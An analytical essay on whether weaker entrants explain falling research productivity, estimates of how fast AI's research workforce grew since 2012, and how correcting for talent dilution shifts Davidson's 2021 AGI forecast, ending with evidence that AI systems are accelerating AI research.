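| Ideas a year from each of the original hundred | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ideas a year from each newcomer | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ideas a year if all the newcomers left | 100 | 100 | 10 |

(If several people have the same idea, they share the credit.)

The first two explanations can imply the same totals at every date. L^λ is proportional to √N if dilution makes L grow as √N and λ is 1, but also if ability stays constant and λ is 0.5. A longer series of totals would not distinguish the two explanations as long as both patterns continued.

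Dilution by weaker entrants and diminishing returns to research labor can occur together, and then their exponents multiply. If effective labor L grows as √N and λ is also 0.5, output grows only as the fourth root of head count, so a hundredfold increase in people produces about three times as many ideas. An estimate of λ based on head counts already includes this dilution.

Only weaker entrants leave the original researchers as productive as before, so the second row of the table separates this cause from the other two. Separating duplicated work from harder problems requires a case like the last row, in which the field shrinks. Fields seldom shrink, which is partly why Cole and Meyer's study of physics hiring is so useful.

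### Do wages reveal ability?

The Moore's law figure uses an "effective number of researchers" rather than a headcount. Bloom and colleagues calculated this number by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This combines equipment and salaries in a single unit. It should also correct for weaker entrants, because they presumably earn less.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, then hires another 100 who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing the new total by the original salary of $100,000 gives 150 effective researchers, which is correct if pay is proportional to ability.

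But this works only if you divide by the pay of someone whose ability stays the same. The average salary in the larger laboratory is $75,000, and dividing by that gives 200, which is the head count. Ekerdt and Wu show algebraically that average pay already reflects average ability, so dividing by it cancels the correction.

Bloom and colleagues used the average pay of graduates, which has a similar problem if the average graduate has become less able. They acknowledge this in a footnote and report similar results when they divide by national income per person instead. But Ekerdt and Wu's plain count of researchers has grown roughly in line with Bloom and colleagues' effective number since 1960, as we would expect if the wage correction removed little of the dilution.

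### More graduates, weaker researchers

Ekerdt and Wu tried to measure the dilution of research talent directly, using their model of how people decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. In the model, each person has a general ability that helps in any graduate job, an ability specific to research, and an ability specific to other graduate work.

The count of researchers is based on a national survey that asks college graduates what they mainly do at work. A researcher is someone in a scientific, engineering or related occupation whose main activity is research or development. The survey began only in 1993, so each occupation's share of researchers was applied to census data going back to 1960.

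Researchers rose from 0.6 percent of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4 percent in 2017. Over the same period, the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10 percent to 37 percent, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6 percent to about 3.7 percent. The research workforce therefore grew because there were many more graduates.

Ekerdt and Wu used two facts about pay to estimate how ability varies. First, the earnings of researchers and other graduates became more unequal. In their model, this happens when a growing group takes in less able people, but duplicated work does not cause it. Second, people who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the average researcher.

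Ekerdt and Wu estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Their July 2026 appendix extends the period to 2021 and puts the fall at 52.6 percent. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. The share of graduates who chose research fell, which slightly raised average ability.

The number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while productivity growth stayed roughly constant, so progress per researcher fell about sixfold. If average ability halved, progress per unit of ability fell only about threefold. On a log scale, where the two factors add up to the total, lower ability accounts for about 37 percent of the fall. Ekerdt and Wu also use a slower growth rate for the number of researchers, 2.6 percent a year, which would raise that share to about 45 percent.

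With productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year and λ equal to 1, the correction raises Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of φ from −0.72 to 0.07. When φ is near zero, a given amount of research effort adds about as much to productivity as it ever did, and growth becomes harder to sustain only because the same addition is a smaller percentage of a larger total. So ideas may not have become harder to find in the stricter sense that the same effort adds less to productivity. If λ were 0.5, φ would be about 0.5, and earlier discoveries would make new ones considerably easier.

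The estimate also implies faster long-run growth. In a standard growth model with the population growing 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow 1.08 percent a year instead of 0.58 percent.

### How far to trust the estimate

Ekerdt and Wu attribute the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates to selection. Earnings could also have become more unequal because employers began to pay more for the same differences in ability. They calculate that if a tenth of the increase had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would shrink by about 15 percent, to roughly 45 percent. Their model implies that graduates' pay advantage over other workers would be about 32 percent larger if graduates had not become less able. An earlier estimate of 30 percent gives some outside support for the size of the effect.

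A more serious problem is the assumption that general ability does not affect whether a graduate goes into research. In the model, someone who barely got into college is as likely to become a researcher as a top student with the same relative talent for research. As colleges expand, the average general ability of researchers therefore falls exactly as much as that of all graduates. If most of the weaker students went into other jobs instead, the average ability of researchers fell less than the estimate suggests. The falling share of graduates in research would also fit this explanation, although Ekerdt and Wu attribute it to changes in the relative rewards of research.

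Immigration could also have slowed the decline by enlarging the talent pool. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' ability fell by 37.6 percent from 1970 to 2021, or by 31.7 percent if they attribute all differences in pay and career choice between immigrants and other workers to ability. They consider the second figure only a bound, because that assumption would make immigrants implausibly able.

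Together, the estimates starting in 1960 and 1970 imply that average ability fell by about a quarter in the 1960s alone. Cole and Meyer found no comparable decline among new physics professors hired from 1963 on. Both results could be right, since physics departments may have kept getting strong candidates while industry hired weaker ones. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply the national figure to any particular field.

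### Following people and cohorts

Measuring the output of the same people as their field grows would give better evidence, but such evidence is scarce. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, write that estimates of each researcher's productivity have "remained elusive".

Age complicates this comparison. Yu, Marschke and colleagues found that the quality of an author's research declines throughout a career, but that the decline is easy to miss because abler authors keep publishing for longer. If the original hundred researchers in the example produced less after twenty years, aging alone might explain it. A fair test would compare people at the same career stage in fields that grew at different speeds.

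The same finding means that comparing newcomers with veterans can mislead. Newcomers include many people who will soon leave, while veterans are those who stayed, so newcomers will tend to look weaker even if every cohort started with the same ability.

Ekerdt and Wu grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted citations to the patents those inventors received in their first ten years. After adjusting for the year of each patent, inventors who started in the 2010s had about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Adjusting for the type of technology and the number of coauthors hardly changed the result.

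But the two groups' first ten years of patents don't overlap in time, so they can only be compared through the cohorts in between. Each step compares relative beginners with people who have already been patenting for several years, which could make each cohort look weaker than the last. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the pattern may reflect less experience rather than less ability.

Tests taken before people start work avoid this problem. Ekerdt and Wu compared scores on an American military aptitude test for two groups of young people, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, scores were lower and more widely spread in the later group. Scores among people in other occupations did not change in this way.

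Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially when a policy expanded PhD enrolment after 2002. This is unusually direct evidence of dilution, because a known policy change caused the expansion.

A growing sector does not always draw in weaker workers, however. In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu found that people who moved from American manufacturing into professional services earned more than the existing workers there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less than the existing workers.

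Test scores and pay are also indirect measures of research ability. To convert a drop in average IQ into a loss of research output, we would need to know how much the lower-scoring students went on to discover.

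## How fast did AI's workforce grow after 2012, and were the newcomers weaker?

AI's research workforce has grown between 7-fold and 46-fold since about 2012, depending on how you count researchers. Newcomers publish less than people who have stayed in the field, and many are inexperienced, but there is little direct evidence that they are less able than earlier newcomers. Useful effort could therefore have grown by a wide range of amounts, with the square root of head count near the lower end.

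### Counting AI researchers

The best match for N in Price's law is the number of different people who write papers. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted the people who wrote preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They counted eight of the site's categories as AI, including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. Their growth rates imply that the number of people with at least one AI preprint in a year grew 46-fold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, or 34 percent a year. Over the same period, the number of authors grew only 2.6-fold in mathematics and 2.2-fold in physics.

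Some of the growth comes from existing researchers who only later began posting on arXiv. The number of computer scientists on arXiv grew 14-fold, while the number in DBLP, an index of formal journal and conference papers, grew 2.3-fold. If wider use of arXiv inflated the AI count as much as the computer science count, the true growth was about 7-fold, or 17 percent a year. This correction is crude, because AI researchers may have taken up arXiv faster or more slowly than other computer scientists, and DBLP is still adding papers from recent years.

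Conference attendance gives a figure in between. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reports 1,676 attendees in 2012 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, an increase of 24 percent a year. Attendance grew 34 percent a year until 2019 and 13 percent a year after that. These numbers include people who only watched online and people who came to find a job or to hire. They may also understate recent growth, since venue capacity limits admission.

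According to Li and colleagues, the number of people submitting papers to ICLR, a deep learning conference founded in 2013, grew 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, which is 50 percent a year. But ICLR was young and fashionable, so many of these authors had probably already published at other conferences. The next edition, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions.

The number of AI faculty at universities has grown much more slowly. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that it nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. They counted a professor who works in several areas as a fraction of a person in each.

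| What the series counts | Period | Growth | Per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People submitting to ICLR | 2017 to 2025 | 25-fold | 50% | Li and colleagues |
| Authors of AI preprints | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 46-fold | 34% | Li and colleagues |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2012 to 2025 | 16-fold | 24% | NeurIPS |
| AI faculty | 2015 to 2024 | almost 2-fold | almost 8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Authors of formal papers in all of computer science | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 2.3-fold | 6.5% | Li and colleagues |

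Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The 21 countries it lists, which do not include China, have about 523,000 in total.

Counting new doctorates would miss a large part of this workforce, because only 42 percent of the Americans in the AI Index data have a PhD. Counting authors would miss many researchers at companies, which built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but wrote only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024. The leading laboratories don't regularly publish how many researchers they employ, so we know least about how fast this group has grown.

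### Why papers are a poor substitute for people

Papers are easier to count than researchers, but the growth rate depends heavily on the database. The number of AI papers on arXiv grew about 42-fold over the thirteen years. In the broader database that Stanford HAI uses, which includes journals and books, AI publications grew only 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024.

Papers per person also change. Chen and colleagues found that papers per AI faculty member doubled in a decade, to more than 4.5 a year. Since the faculty also nearly doubled, papers grew almost fourfold, and counting papers would have overstated the growth of the faculty by a factor of two. But this doesn't mean that everyone in the field became twice as productive. Li and colleagues found that papers per AI author fell by 9.5 percent under fractional counting, because the average author's name appeared on 70 percent more papers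 a year while the average team grew by 87 percent. Professors probably publish more because they have more students and collaborators.

AI tools have since made papers much easier to produce. For its 2026 edition, ICLR rejected submissions that cited nonexistent publications. During the review period, ICLR (2025) had also reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of the same paper. In explaining its submission rules for 2027, ICLR wrote that AI systems can generate "paper-shaped objects" even for users who cannot understand or check the main claims.

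Papers per author hardly rose. Using fractional counting, Li and colleagues attribute 98.9 percent of the growth in computer science papers from 2022 to 2025 to growth in the number of authors. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41 percent, but the many newcomers with few papers kept the average flat.

Author counts from the last two or three years also need some caution. If an AI tool lets somebody finish a paper they would otherwise never have written, the extra paper adds an extra author, who is counted as growth in the workforce. ICLR says that much of the recent rise in submissions, especially in the last year, comes from papers with no author qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions. The evidence for earlier growth is more reliable, since NeurIPS attendance had already grown almost eightfold by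 2019, before AI tools could write a passable paper.

Longer author lists also inflate the head count. A student who labels some data and is listed eighth of ten authors counts as much as a full-time AI researcher. If teams have become more generous about whom they list, N has grown faster than the number of researcher-years.

### What 46-fold growth would mean for effort

Despite these problems, the number of AI authors on arXiv is a defensible series because it counts distinct people and covers the whole boom. The table shows how much effort would have grown under different assumptions about who joined. The ordered-entry figures use a tail index of 2, so effort grows at the average of the field's and the pool's continuously compounded growth rates.

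| How people enter | Growth in effort per year | Over thirteen years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entry | 34% | 46-fold | 2.3 years |
| Ordered entry, pool grows 20% a year | 27% | 22-fold | 2.9 years |
| Ordered entry, pool grows 6.5% a year | 20% | 10-fold | 3.9 years |
| Square root (ordered entry, fixed pool) | 16% | 6.8-fold | 4.7 years |

The 6.5 percent annual growth rate is for everyone who publishes formally in computer science, and would be the right rate to use if AI recruited only computer scientists. The 20 percent figure is a guess that assumes AI also draws in physicists, engineers and students who would once have chosen another subject.

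The results also depend on the tail index. A tail index of 1.56 matches the concentration of papers across science. With that value and a pool growing 6.5 percent a year, effort grows 6.7-fold. This is almost exactly the square root of 46, but the match is not a result of the square-root law. If the pool is fixed instead, effort grows only fourfold.

If head count grew only 7-fold, effort grew 7-fold under random entry and 2.7-fold under the square-root law. Choosing the wrong head-count series can therefore cause about as large a forecasting error as choosing the wrong model of entry.

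### Did the most gifted people join first?

The argument for ordered entry is that AI offered little money before 2012, so the people who worked on it were those with the most interest in the subject and the most ideas. When the money came, it brought in people who would otherwise have done something else.

This can be right only if gifted people chose AI before it was obvious that AI would succeed. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, give reasons for doubt. They followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published in leading machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012. Most of the machine-learning community did not foresee the shift to deep learning. Deep neural networks had existed for decades, but many researchers considered them impractical and theoretically inelegant.

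Scientists who were successful before 2012, or who belonged to established teams, adopted the new methods more slowly. People who stayed close to their earlier topics published more papers, but after the change their work received fewer citations. Bao and colleagues conclude that the shift devalued the expertise that had given incumbents their advantage. The best machine learning researchers of 2011 were therefore not necessarily the best at what the field does now, and some newcomers could overtake them.

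This evidence has limits. Citations partly follow fashion, although Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they check for topic popularity. Some incumbents also led the change, since many of ICLR's founders had been central figures at the older conferences. Most importantly, growth in the fixed-pool model stayed close to the square root even when recruiters often misjudged ability. The change in methods would have to reshuffle researchers more than those errors did to bring growth close to what random entry would produce.

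Higher pay can also draw in gifted people who had better options elsewhere. By 2026 the typical researcher at a frontier laboratory earned around a million dollars a year, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Pay that high has very likely drawn some very able people into AI. But some of the money only moves researchers from one AI employer to another, which adds nobody to the field. Meta, for example, reportedly offered packages of $100 million to people at OpenAI.

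Li and colleagues report that about three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere. From 2010 to 2024, the yearly number of newcomers who had published only in other subjects grew 20-fold, while the number who had already published in computer science grew 7-fold. This is good evidence that newcomers are being drawn from a wider pool.

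It is weaker evidence of an influx of brilliant physicists. Of the 26,104 people who came from other subjects in 2024, 40 percent came from the life sciences and medicine and 35 percent from engineering. Many of them presumably apply AI to their own problems rather than work on improving it. Only about 3,000 people came from physics and astronomy (8 percent) or mathematics (3 percent). These figures cover all of computer science, so the share of physicists among AI's newcomers could be higher. Even 3,000 such people in a year could matter a lot if they are good and ability is very unequal.

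The number of Chinese papers among the world's 100 most cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number from the United States fell from 64 to 46, according to Stanford HAI. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. If nearly all the best people had been in the field by 2012, we would expect these numbers to change less. But the list always has 100 papers, so it can't show whether the number of excellent papers has grown.

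Migration used to give American laboratories in particular more researchers to hire, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. More still arrive than leave, but the average net inflow dropped from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Migration doesn't change the number of researchers worldwide, though it may change what those who move can do.

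**Major results.** Some of the field's best-known work comes from people who joined after 2012. ICLR (2026) gave a Test of Time award to a paper by Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala about neural networks that learn to generate images. Radford started publishing after 2012 and was later first author of the papers on OpenAI's first two GPT models. Such cases rule out the strictest kind of ordered entry, in which no newcomer is better than anyone already there. They can't show how common such people are, because a few of the tens of thousands who joined would be outstanding even if average ability had dropped a long way.

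### What newcomers publish

Papers per AI author fell by 9.5 percent while the number of authors grew 46-fold, so paper counts show almost no sign of dilution. If output had grown as the square root of the number of authors, papers per author would have fallen by 85 percent. But paper counts are a poor measure of quality, and the average paper could have got worse.

Newcomers publish less than veterans. Among computer scientists who posted on arXiv in 2025, those who first posted there after 2021 averaged 0.33 papers that year under fractional counting, while those active in both 2021 and 2025 averaged 0.99. The gap exists mostly because people who publish less are less likely to keep posting. Those active in 2021 but not in 2025 had averaged 0.34 papers in 2021, almost the same as the later newcomers.

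A fairer test compares authors in their first year on arXiv at two dates. The share credited with less than a quarter of a paper rose from 47 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2025. Larger teams probably explain most of this rise, rather than weaker newcomers. The share also rose from 20 to 27 percent among people who had been posting for at least four years, who would not be expected to have become less able, and nine tenths of all the low-output authors in 2025 had a single paper with at least five authors.

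ICLR's review results are closer to a measure of quality. Submissions without a qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted at about half the rate of those that had one, even excluding papers that ICLR rejected without a full review. If the acceptance rate measured ability, a group with half the usual rate that makes up a fifth of submissions would lower the overall average by 10 percent, far less than the 85 percent that the square root requires. ICLR also notes that many of this group's papers were excellent. The comparison provides little evidence about long-run change, since it covers one year and the group includes people who used AI to produce papers they did not understand.

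### How much inexperience matters

A young workforce may be less productive for a while even if it is just as talented. People need time to learn which experiments are worth running, and a newcomer may take up more of a senior colleague's time than the newcomer's work saves.

Suppose newcomers contribute nothing for their first D years and are then as productive as everybody else. If nobody leaves and head count grows as e^(gt), the number of productive people today is the head count of D years ago:

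N(t − D) = e^(−gD) × N(t).

Because the factor e^(−gD) does not depend on the date, the delay lowers the level of effort by a fixed proportion and leaves its growth rate at g. If a constant fraction of people leave each year, the factor is smaller but still constant.

If a field grows by 34 percent a year and newcomers take three years to become productive, only 41 percent of the people in it are productive. In a field of 10,000 people, that is about 4,100. A year later, both numbers have grown by 34 percent, so the field has 13,400 people, of whom 5,500 are productive.

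The delay does matter when growth speeds up. If the field had been growing at 5 percent a year before the boom, 86 percent of its members would have had at least three years of experience. After several years of 34 percent growth, the share falls to 41 percent. A 46-fold increase in head count would then mean only a 22-fold increase in productive people, or 27 percent a year on average over the thirteen years. This loss happens only once, though it can look permanent when measured over the boom alone. The field recovers it when growth slows, because the last large cohorts gain experience while fewer newcomers arrive. NeurIPS attendance suggests that this recovery may have begun after 2019.

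The result depends on the delay staying constant. If it lengthened by one month every year, effort would grow a twelfth more slowly than head count (31 percent a year instead of 34 percent). This could happen if there were too few experienced people to train the rest. ICLR's organizers worry about a similar shortage of experts to review newcomers' papers in a fast-growing field.

So far, most newcomers seem to have someone to learn from. Among people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, Li and colleagues identified 158,870 whose first paper had an experienced coauthor and 15,331 whose coauthors, if any, were also new. In the first group, 71 percent published again within three years, compared with 52 percent in the second. Experienced coauthors may help newcomers keep publishing, or they may pick the more promising students. Many people who are new to arXiv have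 also done research before.

### Can pay show who is better?

If pay reflected ability, we could use it to measure both dilution and inequality among AI researchers. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use pay to defend their assumption that average quality stayed the same. Their model of AI progress measures labour by a plain count of people in computing occupations, and they point out that these occupations have paid a constant premium over the average wage since 1970.

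A constant premium is weak evidence that ability stayed constant. Employers' demand for computing skills has grown enormously since 1970, which would have raised the premium if nothing else had changed, but weaker recruits could have offset that rise. Computing occupations also include far more people than AI research does.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that pay in AI research ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar at a frontier laboratory, about 600 times as much. It argues that we should expect large pay gaps even if differences in ability were small, so the superstar is not necessarily hundreds of times better.

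This is the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people cannot name the runner who came second. Two slower sprinters can't combine to beat a faster one. A plumber, by contrast, can serve only one customer at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns only slightly more. An actor at the 90th percentile of earnings makes 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

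AI research meets the first condition because one improvement to a model can reach all of its users. Suppose one candidate for a job would raise a company's annual revenue of $10 billion by 10 percent and the next best would raise it by 9 percent. The first candidate's contribution is 11 percent larger, which is worth an extra $100 million a year to the company. If the runner-up would take the job for $1 million a year, the company could pay the first candidate up to $101 million, about a hundred times as much, and be no worse off.

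Epoch AI mentions several other reasons for high pay, none of which would make a researcher better at research. Companies believe they are in a race, so even a small advantage may be worth a lot to them. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that a competitor has not run, and many manage teams. Companies might also be overestimating how much the best people matter.

If differences in ability are smaller than the pay gaps suggest, the tail index is higher, and we should expect less dilution when the most able people in a fixed pool join first. For example, if pay rose with the fifth power of ability, a hundredfold gap in pay would mean only a 2.5-fold gap in ability, and a tail index of 2 for pay would correspond to 10 for ability. The 46-fold growth in AI authors would then mean about 32-fold growth in effort, even if the most able people had joined first and the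 pool had never grown. The fifth power is only an illustration, and Epoch AI says it knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers.

Epoch AI thinks the second condition holds because computing power is scarce. A laboratory can run only a limited number of large experiments, so somebody has to choose which ones to run. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they find the same two insights and miss the third.

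In this example, quality matters more than quantity even though the superstar is only one and a half times as good. The example also shows how effort can grow slowly without any dilution of ability. If a laboratory doubles its staff with equally able people but the number of experiments stays at ten, it may learn almost nothing new. Such duplicated work lowers λ, the response of new ideas to more effort.

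It is unclear how much this limit has constrained research. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, far faster than any count of researchers, so there is now much more computing power per researcher. But a good part of that capacity serves customers, and the most important experiments have also become larger. If a laboratory has ten times as many chips but each large experiment needs ten times as many, it can run no more of them than before.

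## What would slower growth in talent change in a forecast?

Slower growth in talent would lower a forecast that counts researcher-years, but usually by less than half, and sometimes not at all. In a well-known forecast from 2021, applying the square-root law to AI alone cuts the probability of success by 2036 from about 8 percent to 5 percent, while applying it to all research fields leaves the probability unchanged. Since then, AI systems have taken over so much of the work that the number of human researchers is no longer a good measure of research labour.

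### How much of all AI research is recent?

If effort has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, the effort made s years ago was e^(−gs) times today's. Adding this up over the whole past gives a total of 1/g, measured in years of work at today's level. The last T years contribute (1 − e^(−gT))/g, so their share of all past effort is

1 − e^(−gT).

With g = 11% and T = 14, which covers 2012 to 2026, the share is about 79 percent. At half that growth rate, it is about 54 percent. Put differently, total effort to date has grown 4.7-fold since 2012 in the first case and 2.2-fold in the second. (The formula assumes that growth began infinitely long ago. Starting in 1956 instead raises the 54 percent to 55 and leaves the 79 percent unchanged.)

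The growth rate therefore affects how much you should learn from past failure. If four fifths of the work was done after 2012, earlier researchers' failure to build a human-level AI is weak evidence that it is hard. If they did nearly half of the work, their failure is stronger evidence. The growth rate also determines how quickly new work adds to the total. One more year at today's level adds 11 percent in the first case and 5.5 percent in the second.

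### Davidson's forecast

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The paper imagines a forecaster isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, who hears only how much work and computing power went into AI each year and that AGI has not yet arrived.

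Davidson's forecasts are now out of date. They deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, which no forecaster in 2026 would want to ignore. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation now implies superintelligence within a year. But Davidson's model is still useful for seeing how a correction for talent would change a forecast, because it specifies how researcher-years enter the calculation.

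The model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year.

1. Before any research has taken place, the chance that the first trial succeeds is 1/300 in Davidson's central case.
2. After n failed trials, the chance for the next one drops to 1/(300 + n).
3. The chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is then m/(299 + n + m).

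From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed trials, and 16 more would follow by 2036. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent. This result depends heavily on the low starting point. Laplace's rule of succession, the older formula that Davidson generalized, starts at one half. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), using that rule when the field was founded would have given a 91 percent probability of AGI within ten years.

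Counting calendar years as trials ignores how many people are working. In a second version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Davidson derived this from the production function for ideas, with λ equal to 1 and φ below 1, which makes the level of technology proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, the power is 2, and a 1 percent increase in researcher-years raises the level of technology by 2.01 percent. If every 1 percent improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, then every 1 percent increase in researcher-years is also equally likely to produce it.

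When effort grows exponentially, the number of these trials per year is constant and roughly proportional to the growth rate. Growth of 11 percent gives between ten and eleven trials a year, and halving the growth rate roughly halves that number.

To find the chance of success in one such trial, Davidson needed to know how fast a typical research field grows. He used 4.3 percent a year. If AI had grown at that rate, the forecast would be the same as with calendar years. If AI grows faster, each calendar year counts as more than one typical year of research:

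| Growth of AI research | Typical years, 1956–2020 | Typical years, 2020–2036 | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 103 | 26 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 159 | 40 | 7.9% |

Davidson's central case assumed 11 percent growth. If useful effort grew at only half that rate, the formula gives a probability of about 5 percent. The probability falls by less than half because the slower rate also reduces the number of past failures. Less useful effort has gone into AI than the head count suggests, so the lack of success so far should discourage us less.

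The change is small compared with the other uncertainties. Estimates of the growth of AI research in Davidson's sources range from 3 to 21 percent a year, and at 21 percent the model's forecast is 11 percent. The first-trial probability matters even more. At 11 percent growth, the forecast is 3.3 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 13 percent with 1/100. Davidson also gave the researcher-year version an initial weight of only 30 percent in his overall forecast, so the correction would lower that forecast by roughly one percentage point.

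A different definition of a trial would make the forecast depend more on the growth rate. If each researcher-year were a trial, and the forecaster had almost no idea in advance how many would be needed, the chance of success in the next T years would be 1 − e^(−gT), the same expression as the share of past effort. Over fourteen years that is 79 percent at 11 percent growth and 54 percent at half the rate. Davidson rejected this definition because past failure would never lower the forecast. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the estimated chance of success in the following year would be as high as ever.

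### Why the correction may cancel

The drop from 8 to 5 percent comes from applying the square root to AI but not to the typical field. That is hard to justify if the square root is supposed to be a general law about scientists.

If the square-root law applies in every field, effort in the typical field grows at about 2.15 percent a year instead of 4.3, so the field goes through half as many trials. Each trial must then have about twice the chance of success to keep the typical field's forecast the same. AI also goes through half as many trials, each with twice the chance of success, so its forecast stays at 8 percent.

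Davidson noted in a footnote that raising the number of researchers to a power below one would leave his results unchanged. Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters, and a power that both fields share cancels out. He was thinking of diminishing returns when many people work in parallel, but the same algebra applies if new researchers are weaker.

A square root therefore matters only if AI diluted its talent more than the comparison fields did. There is some reason to think it did, because under ordered entry dilution depends on how far a field outgrows its talent pool, and a fast-growing field will usually outgrow its pool by more. Suppose the tail index is 2 and the talent pools of AI and the typical field both grow 3 percent a year. AI's effort then grows about 7 percent a year, the typical field's grows about 3.65 percent, and the forecast is a little under 7 percent. But if AI's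 pool grew much faster than other fields' pools, because the boom attracted students and people from other subjects, AI could have diluted its talent less than those fields did. The correction would then raise the forecast.

The two growth rates Davidson compared also measure different things. The 4.3 percent is the growth in Bloom and colleagues' *effective* number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, which is meant to account for quality. The 11 percent for AI is the growth in peer-reviewed papers over twenty years, with no adjustment for quality. Davidson wrote that he would have preferred to use the number of researchers, adjusted for their quality, but he found no source for it.

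The wage correction seems to have removed little of the dilution from the typical field's rate of 4.3 percent. That rate is probably close to the growth in head count, so it needs its own correction, as AI's does. If the wage correction did remove the dilution, we should correct only AI's rate, and the forecast falls to 5 percent.

Ekerdt and Wu's estimates give a rough idea of how large that should be. The number of American researchers rose about sixfold from 1960 to 2017 while their average ability halved, so effort rose about threefold. Effort therefore grew roughly as the head count raised to the power of 0.6, which is close to a square root.

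| Where talent is diluted | Growth in effort, AI | Growth in effort, typical field | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11% | 4.3% | 8% |
| Square root in both | 5.5% | 2.15% | 8% |
| Square root in AI, power of 0.6 elsewhere | 5.5% | 2.6% | 7% |
| Square root in AI only | 5.5% | 4.3% | 5% |

The third row seems the most reasonable if you accept the square root for AI at all. It probably overstates dilution elsewhere, because Ekerdt and Wu assumed that general ability has no effect on which graduates go into research. If so, the answer is between 5 and 7 percent. Even the largest correction in the table is about the same size as one Davidson considered for a different reason. When he doubled the growth rate of the typical field to 8.6 percent, because some fields grow that fast, his central estimate fell to 5.1 percent.

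The error cancels only if the forecaster calibrates AI against other fields. A forecaster who instead directly estimates how much useful effort AGI requires and how fast the field supplies it has no such comparison, so treating a 46-fold increase in people as a 46-fold increase in effort could be a serious mistake.

### When some of the researchers are software

All of this assumes that people do the research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of it, and a laboratory can run many copies of the same system.

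The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

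The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the supply of research labour by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. To double overall progress through software alone, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power does not grow any faster, labour has to increase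 by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her rough estimate to a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

Other evidence points in the same direction but gives a much weaker bound. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old. He says some of his colleagues disagree.

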